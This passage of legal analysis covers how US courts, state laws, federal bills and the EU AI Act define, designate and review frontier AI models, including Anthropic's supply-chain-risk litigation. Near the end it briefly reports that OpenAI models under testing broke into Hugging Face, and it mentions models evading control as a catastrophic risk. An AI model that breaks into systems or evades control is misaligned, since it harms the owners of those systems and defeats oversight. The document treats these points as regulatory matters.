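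Katsas accepted the Secretary's preference for a "clean break" over reviewing Claude's uses system by system. He also rejected the retaliation claim, because the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused a contract term. That refusal explains the timing of the exclusion fairly well, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, a measure at issue in the case before Lin. But the courts disagree about more than scope, because Lin also found that the formal designation itself was retaliation.

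The majority held that a chance to respond after the designation satisfied due process because the department had to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. This argument from urgency is the weaker part of the ruling, since Hegseth had allowed the department to keep using Claude for up to six months. But the judges had already shown their reluctance to intervene when they refused to suspend the designation in April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial management of wartime technology.

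On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* therefore advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding.

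### Designations that rest on secret evidence

The government filed its whole record publicly in Lin's case, so secrecy mattered little. It would matter much more in a dispute over the classified test under Executive Order 14409. Judges have dealt with secret evidence mainly in cases about foreign investment, terrorism and Chinese companies.

The leading case on what evidence a company may see is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace used by the Navy. President Obama ordered it to sell them on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. It also held that the government had to show Ralls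 the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before taking its property. The court did not need the classified evidence because it never decided whether the wind farms were dangerous, and its ruling did not entitle Ralls to keep the projects.

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has led to several more court cases. Xiaomi, a phone maker, challenged its listing on an earlier version, which would have barred Americans from investing in the company. The judge reviewed a short memorandum in which the department based the listing on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry, as had some 500 other business people. In March 2021 the judge suspended the listing for lack of substantial evidence, and the department later agreed to remove Xiaomi.

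Courts looked more deferential in 2025, when two companies lost challenges to their designations. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that the judge relied partly on an article suggesting a link between Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and a Chinese military electronics company. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, lost that September, and the law firm White & Case cited the case as a warning about the strong deference officials receive.

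The D.C. Circuit reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI ruling in August 2026. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that due process applied because the listing both damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically excluded it from some government contracts. The department should therefore have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before deciding. The department said that a company with advance notice might hide its links to China, but did not explain how Hesai would do so. Garcia did not consider whether the evidence was good enough, and the court left Hesai on the list while the department corrected its procedure.

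Garcia (2026) rejected a similar complaint about notice in the other case, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. DJI had argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, not that it had lost the right to compete for government contracts, and it still led the world market. Garcia also accepted a news article as enough evidence that DJI received Chinese state support. But the department had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The lower court had upheld that finding without reading the classified explanation, by piecing together reasons from elsewhere in the file. Garcia sent the case back so that the judge could read the explanation, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the agency's own reasons.

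A third Chinese company, the drug-research firm WuXi AppTec, won an injunction the same month. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the judge found all three of the department's reasons factually deficient.

These cases suggest that officials can keep evidence secret but cannot use secrecy to avoid giving reasons. A company may still lose because of a document its lawyers have never seen. The government can also argue that it had no time to give notice, as it successfully did against Anthropic.

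### Barriers to review

A court might dismiss a company's suit over Executive Order 14409 before considering the evidence. Congress can exempt a field from ordinary judicial review, as it did for export controls, and a mere request may not count as final agency action. Four other obstacles apply more widely.

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the president's own decisions, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a claim that he exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump lacked the power to issue his directive. But she blocked agencies from carrying it out because doing so violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Trump assigned the work under Executive Order 14409 to named officials, so a company could usually sue them instead of the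 president.

The APA also bars courts from reviewing decisions that a law leaves so completely to an agency's discretion that a judge has no standard to apply. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court would not review under the APA whether the CIA director had good reason to dismiss an employee, but it allowed the employee's constitutional claims. The NSA director could argue that setting a secret threshold for hacking ability is the same kind of judgement. Published criteria would weaken that argument. The D.C. Circuit said in *Padula v. Webster* (1987) that even an internal policy can give a judge a standard to apply if the agency meant it to be binding, but officials would reply that the August framework is voluntary.

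Standing requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the official caused and a court can remedy. A company need not prove that it would have won the benefit it sought. In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court let builders challenge a city's preference for minority-owned firms if they were ready to bid and the preference kept them from competing on equal terms.

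Section 5(c) of the order denies any enforceable rights, but it leaves rights under other laws intact, so it is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. Hesai, for instance, won on constitutional grounds even though the statute behind the Pentagon's list did not require advance notice. A developer could also sue under the APA to stop an agency from disclosing the developer's trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids officials to reveal them without legal authority.

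### Three possible plaintiffs

If the NSA director designated a model as a covered frontier model and its developer disagreed, Hesai's argument would fail because the designation does not take away any contract or legal right. The designation may not even hurt the developer's reputation, since customers could take it as proof that the model is powerful.

The developer would have a stronger case if an agency attached a consequence, such as refusing to buy covered models that had skipped the review. The developer could then cite *Hesai* and ask for notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. The agency might tell it only that its model had exceeded the threshold, and withhold the tasks and the score. A judge could read those privately, and under the *DJI* ruling the government's lawyers could not later substitute a better reason. But a consistent test result would be much stronger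 evidence than Michael's memo or an award to Xiaomi's founder. The developer would probably win on procedure but lose on substance. Even a win might come too late, since Hesai waited more than two years for its ruling and most AI models are obsolete by then.

Officials might instead use section 4713 against a developer that refused to take part in the review. Refusal alone should not justify a designation, even under Katsas's reading, because withholding an unreleased model is not "manipulating" a product. But the department could probably cite some task that the developer had trained its existing models to refuse. The developer would then need evidence that the department's real motive was to punish it for something it had said.

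A company that is denied trusted-partner status, such as a bank or a power company, would find it easier to show injury if a developer had proposed it and officials had removed it from the list. But it would have difficulty identifying a law that the officials broke. Trump's order gives it no right to access, and a private refusal does not label it a security risk, as Hegseth labeled Anthropic in his announcement. If the partner criteria are as loose as they appear, a judge may also have no standard for reviewing the refusal.

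The best claim for a company denied access would be that officials had an unconstitutional motive. Under *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the government may not deny a benefit because of a person's speech, even if the person had no right to the benefit. A bank that lost access after criticising the administration could therefore sue, but it would need evidence like the posts and memo in Anthropic's case, which more careful officials would not put in writing. A foreign company without property or a substantial presence in the United States may be unable to claim these protections at all.

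A competitor of a chosen partner has the hardest case to make, though courts sometimes treat stronger competition as an injury. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), the D.C. Circuit let scientists who worked with adult stem cells challenge guidelines that opened federal grants to research on embryonic stem cells. A software company could similarly argue that its rival was using an unreleased model to find and fix flaws months before it could.

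But unequal treatment can be lawful. DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said were in a similar position. Garcia replied that an agency that has made decisions about two similar companies must explain why it treated them differently, but it need not search for every comparable company before acting on one. The competitor should therefore ask for access first and sue if officials refuse. It may be unable to ask if officials consider only names that developers submit. In that case, the developer would have left the competitor out, rather than the government, and a private company can generally choose its customers unless it breaks another law, such as antitrust law.

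A competitor that won in court might still gain little. A judge could order officials to reconsider the list or to stop approving the rival, but could not easily make the developer supply the model to the competitor. The rival's advantage would also end once the model went on general sale, which took only 13 days for GPT-5.6. A court can still hear a dispute that ends too quickly for a normal lawsuit if the plaintiff is likely to face it again. The competitor might meet that condition, since officials can clear a new set of partners for each model.

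## State laws and bills in Congress: definitions written by legislatures

A judge can more easily review a dispute over coverage when a legislature has written the definition into law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Members of Congress have proposed bills with the same computing threshold, but none has passed.

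### One definition in three states

*California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words.

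| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | The same | The same |
| Filing needed to operate in the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
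| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |
| Who advises on changes | Department of Technology | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency |

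All three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few for the model to be covered, and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is enough for the model to be covered. The states do not mention artificial training data or crashed training runs, two of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, so officials in the three states could reach different totals for the same model.

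It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model counts as a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, which seems to exclude a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it with little computing power. Illinois left those words out, so someone could argue that a bank with revenue above $500 million becomes a large frontier developer there by fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model. A court would probably reject this argument because Illinois largely copied the other two laws, but the agency could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

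### Who can be fined

All frontier developers have some duties, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would have to publish a report on its frontier model, yet the attorney general could not fine it under those clauses for not publishing one.

New York's original law would have covered such a laboratory. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*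 explains. Revenue is easier to check than spending on computing, and companies benefit from the same test in every state. But revenue reflects a company's sales, which can be a poor guide to what an unreleased model can do.

### What developers must publish or file

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report mostly contains basic information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The states define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level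 help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

No official has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period. Giving trusted partners early access can still trigger the report, because "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model (Illinois adds researching it). A bank that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software is probably not evaluating the model, so the exception would not apply. On that reading, if GPT-5.6 took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had to publish a report when the limited preview began rather than at the general release. A developer may black out material to protect national security or trade secrets, but must explain why as far as it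 safely can.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, defines their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and explains how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The legislature sets the computing threshold but leaves the capability threshold to each company, which can be fined for breaking its own framework. Legislators therefore do not have to write hacking tests, but a framework with lenient thresholds is easier to comply with than a strict one. Illinois will require outside auditors to check compliance, though its law does not tell them to judge whether the company's thresholds are strict enough.

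The state laws also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which Executive Order 14409 barely addresses. Large developers must send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials must protect these summaries from unauthorised access, so the public learns little from them.

New York and Illinois go further by forbidding a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, major owners and contacts, and neither law sets a safety standard for accepting or rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company of this size. Both states must publish the names of the companies that file, which will give the public an official list of large frontier developers.

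### Updating the state definitions

No state agency can change the 10^26 figure by itself. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions. The New York and Illinois agencies can recommend changes in annual reports starting in 2028 and 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements.

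The California department that advises on definitions must consider whether developers can tell that they are covered before they start training or deploying a model, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible, but they favour definitions based on computing power and revenue over those based on capability. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and guidance, but it can hardly consider a classified threshold or the unpublished August framework.

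The legislature admitted in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to pass another law. Until it does, the act does not cover small models that are dangerous.

### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, with their $1 billion spending test, would regulate the company itself. They compare AI developers to banks and insurers, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The safety of an AI model used by millions of people depends heavily on what its developer does after release, because the model needs continuing protection against new attacks. An approved medicine, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

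They also argue that some serious dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method that a company failed to protect, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also own one model that is good at carrying out long tasks but knows nothing useful about pathogens, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Together the two could be more dangerous than either alone. Many small models working together could also do work that regulators expected only from a large one. Officials who examine each model against a threshold could miss these dangers.

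A threshold based on research spending could miss a small company with one dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in exempting small companies, since officials have little expertise and should concentrate it on the few firms at the frontier. That is a fair reason to look at those firms first, but it weakens as training gets cheaper. Their sample wording is also less precise than its dollar figure suggests. It counts only research aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company near the threshold could dispute which projects count.

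A rule that covers a company such as OpenAI also doesn't specify which of its models the company must show the government before release. Officials would need either a second test for models or a duty to submit everything, including minor updates. This gap is tolerable if the main duties concern security and internal controls, but a company test is not enough for a scheme built around individual releases.

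Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed approach, in which a model's features trigger coverage and the duties apply to the company's wider activities. The three states chose roughly this approach. Their laws cover companies that train a frontier model, use revenue to determine which of them have heavier duties, and require the safety framework to address matters such as theft, internal governance and internal use.

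### An agency that keeps updating the definition

The opposite approach is to keep the focus on models and let experts update the definition as technology changes. California nearly did this in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to update the bill's computing thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the yearly review but made it advisory.

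An agency could act faster than a legislature, and with a broad enough mandate it could add a specialised biology model that used little computing power to the definition, or drop models that have become ordinary. Drug law offers a precedent. Chemists used to escape prosecution by slightly altering a banned drug, so Congress let the Attorney General ban new substances temporarily while officials studied them. He had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider listed factors and publish 30 days' notice, and the ban expired unless officials completed the ordinary process. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld this power even though breaking the ban was a crime. Congress could probably give an agency a similar power over AI models.

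Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that an agency would do the job well. They argue that the government has few people who understand frontier training, and that even regular updates would not help much if training computation keeps getting worse as a guide to capability. The second point is more an argument against computing thresholds than against agencies, since an agency could also be allowed to use capability tests. The first is harder to answer, because the Commerce Department had the power to revise Biden's 10^26 figure for models and never did, although it had only 15 months. A power to update does little without staff and a deadline, and each change also creates new disputes about how to count computation.

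### The federal bills

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider whether to keep relying on companies' voluntary cooperation or require tests of certain models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require such tests for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy a covered system without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme and providing material such as code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

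The senators did not require a model to pass a test before release, so a developer that cooperated could deploy one with alarming test results. But an official might delay a release without formally refusing it by demanding more material than the company could quickly supply. A time limit on requests would reduce that risk.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill closer to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test for large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that it would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from the basic duties,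 which no state does.

The draft's definition would apply automatically, without an official designating models. The director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would recommend changes to key definitions every year, starting by January 2028. The Commerce Secretary could make rules on when a modified model needs a new report, which the states leave mostly to developers to decide. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a judge for an injunction. A developer would therefore get a hearing before an injunction was imposed, unlike Anthropic when Commerce sent its export letter.

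The draft also relies heavily on private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to check that large developers follow the law and that their frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois's audits do not include the second check. The first audit would take place within a year of enactment, and later ones every six months. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for losing its independence, using obsolete methods or breaking the rules.

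The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

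The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the simple revenue test. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending. A "very large" developer would have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in qualifying spending. Each higher tier would carry all the duties of the tiers below it. This test is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and would cover a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales, but a laboratory with no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers.

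The bill would give developers continuing duties to publish information about frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. It would not determine who may use a model before release, so an official would need authority from another source to choose trusted partners.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would use a capability threshold instead of a computing threshold, so it could cover a small specialised model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

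### Whether federal law would replace the state definitions

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while organisations including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

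*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA warned that states could define AI products differently and leave companies uncertain. The three frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because their definitions are almost identical, though his warning may be true of AI law in general. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is stronger if Congress sets a fixed threshold and bars states from trying a better one.

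Trahan has since changed course. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 her office released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but had not released the full text ten days later. Under the revised bill, a state could presumably use a lower computing threshold than the federal one. Companies would lose the single national rule they want, but they could still comply everywhere by following the strictest state's law.

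Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear how the party will approach AI and that states may move faster.

### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent body

Some proposals would give decisions about models to a body that the president does not control. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal suggested an independent oversight body to license advanced AI. Congress traditionally made such bodies independent by giving their members fixed terms and allowing the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had approved this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

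*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) let the president remove the heads of independent agencies. The case arose after Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. A new AI commission could still have expert members and fixed terms, but the president could dismiss a member who refused to designate a particular company's model, or who insisted on designating a model the president wanted to exempt. Reserving seats for both parties would not help much. Trump removed the FTC's other Democrat when he dismissed Slaughter, which left only Republicans.

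In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Court suggested an exception for the Federal Reserve, which it described as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". A new regulator that decides which products need government review would have a weaker claim to a similar exception because it looks much more like an ordinary agency.

The federal bills are mostly unaffected because they do not depend on this kind of independence. The Energy Secretary already serves at the president's pleasure, and under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Licensed private auditors would be somewhat better protected, since the president does not employ them. But Congress could not simply let them decide which models are covered. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run the telephone subsidy fund because the FCC kept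 the final say.

Even if Congress cannot protect an official from being removed, it can protect the official's decision by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and court review. The president could replace an official who reached an unwelcome conclusion, but the replacement would have to justify a different conclusion from the evidence. A numerical threshold gives more protection, because a model above 10^26 operations is covered regardless of who runs the agency.

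A state such as California or New York could still create a board whose members the governor cannot easily dismiss, if the state's own constitution allows it. *Slaughter* does not prevent this, because it concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. The board could update the state's definition on expert advice, as SB 1047 proposed, unless Congress passed a law overriding it.

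## The EU AI Act: designation with published criteria and a right to contest

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can update the legal definition of a powerful AI model. California considered a similar arrangement but dropped it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models or from others with a similar effect. The Commission applies the definition through its AI Office. The criteria are public and developers can contest the result, whereas the threshold under Executive Order 14409 is secret.

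### How a model enters the category

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

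The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets the test | Developer | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after it becomes known that it will |
| Argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Developer | With the notification |
| Accept or reject the arguments | Commission | None |
| Designate a model individually | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | None |
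| Ask for reassessment of an individual designation | Developer | At least six months after the decision, with new reasons |
| Publish a list of models in the category | Commission | None for the first list, which it must then keep up to date |

The European Commission expects developers to estimate the number of operations before a large training run begins, so the two-week notification period can end months before the model is finished. Early notification gives the AI Office advance warning, but a developer that wants to contest the classification must describe the abilities of a model it cannot yet test. The Commission says it may consider information that arrives later.

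A developer that contests the presumption must prove its case, and the Act treats success as exceptional. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Safeguards generally do not help, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the test until the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, so filing an objection does not postpone them.

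The presumption may still be fairly easy to rebut for some models, because they are compared with the most advanced models, which keep improving while the threshold has stayed the same. A company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 could probably show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. If Bertuzzi was right in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, the AI Office may have to examine many such claims.

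Individual designation is meant for models that the computing threshold misses. The scientific panel can prompt a designation with a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to follow the alert. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began.

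Only developers whose models the Commission has designated individually have a right to reassessment after six months. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer that fails to rebut the presumption, although the Commission says its decision may set conditions for looking at the model again.

### Where the Commission has discretion

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model individually. The first four criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences. The other three are the model's results on benchmarks and evaluations (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once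 at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The annex assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no minimum score. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows. The Commission could designate a small model because it acts autonomously and uses tools, or an unremarkable one because millions of people depend on it. For AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

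The word "equivalent" adds to this freedom, because the Act does not specify how close a model must come to the leaders, or how to compare a model that excels at hacking with one that is good at everything. The Act also allows the Commission to rely on equivalent impact instead of equivalent capabilities. Impact is harder to connect with danger, since a popular writing assistant may have far more users than a model that can break into networks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a separate study published by the Joint Research Centre, examines this question.

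A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations still belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission does not expect its developer to notify anyone or comply with the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model. This is convenient for small developers, but the AI Office has to find such models itself.

The Commission can change both the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by a delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements a law without a new vote on the whole text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission judges when they are necessary.

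EU law limits this kind of delegation more explicitly than American law does. The EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only the non-essential elements of a law. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would almost certainly count as non-essential, since the Act expressly allows the number to be changed. Replacing the computing threshold with a hacking test would be riskier, although Article 51 also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities.

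### What a developer must do before release

Developers of models in the category must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

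Under the code, a developer should write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and includes the opinions of any outside evaluators. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The AI Office should have the report by the time of release, but a developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version immediately.

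The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and there is no waiting period, so a developer could release the model the same day it submits the report. This gives officials less time than the 30 days in Trump's order, but the report must include the developer's reasoning, which the order does not require.

The Act has no category of trusted partners. The code treats limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce risk, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* interprets Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as such a measure. The developer chooses these users without official approval.

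Giving partners early access can still make the developer's duties apply sooner. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Giving a Dutch bank an unreleased model so that the bank can repair its software probably counts. The Commission also counts some purely internal uses, such as those essential to a service sold to EU customers.

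It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that stays in the laboratory. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that this exclusion may have left the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July outside the Act, because OpenAI was still testing them. The duty to notify before training ends suggests that the Act can apply before release, at least to a model that the developer means to sell. But if a developer never intends to release a model, the Commission would struggle to show that the Act applies.

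The Commission's definition of a single model creates a further gap. The Commission counts all versions that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever their names. Models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a version of such a model released now could also get the extra time, even if later training has made it much more capable. Outsiders often cannot tell when this applies because developers seldom disclose which pre-training run a version came from.

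### Powers in force since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in serious cases, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

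The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published that week, fits the earlier date better. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 companies had received copyright questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. A request comes before any formal investigation and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing.

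If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. It may appoint outside experts after checking their independence, including any contracts with developers over the previous 12 months. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, whereas CAISI's testers in the United States depend on agreements for comparable access.

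The regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, but officials would need to know about the problem before the release date. Early notification could help with that.

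As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating a model individually or ruling on a developer's attempt to rebut the presumption. The Commission also hasn't published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. It must have some idea which models belong on the list, because Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Article 52 lets the Commission protect trade secrets in the list, but that is a poor reason to withhold the names of models already on sale.

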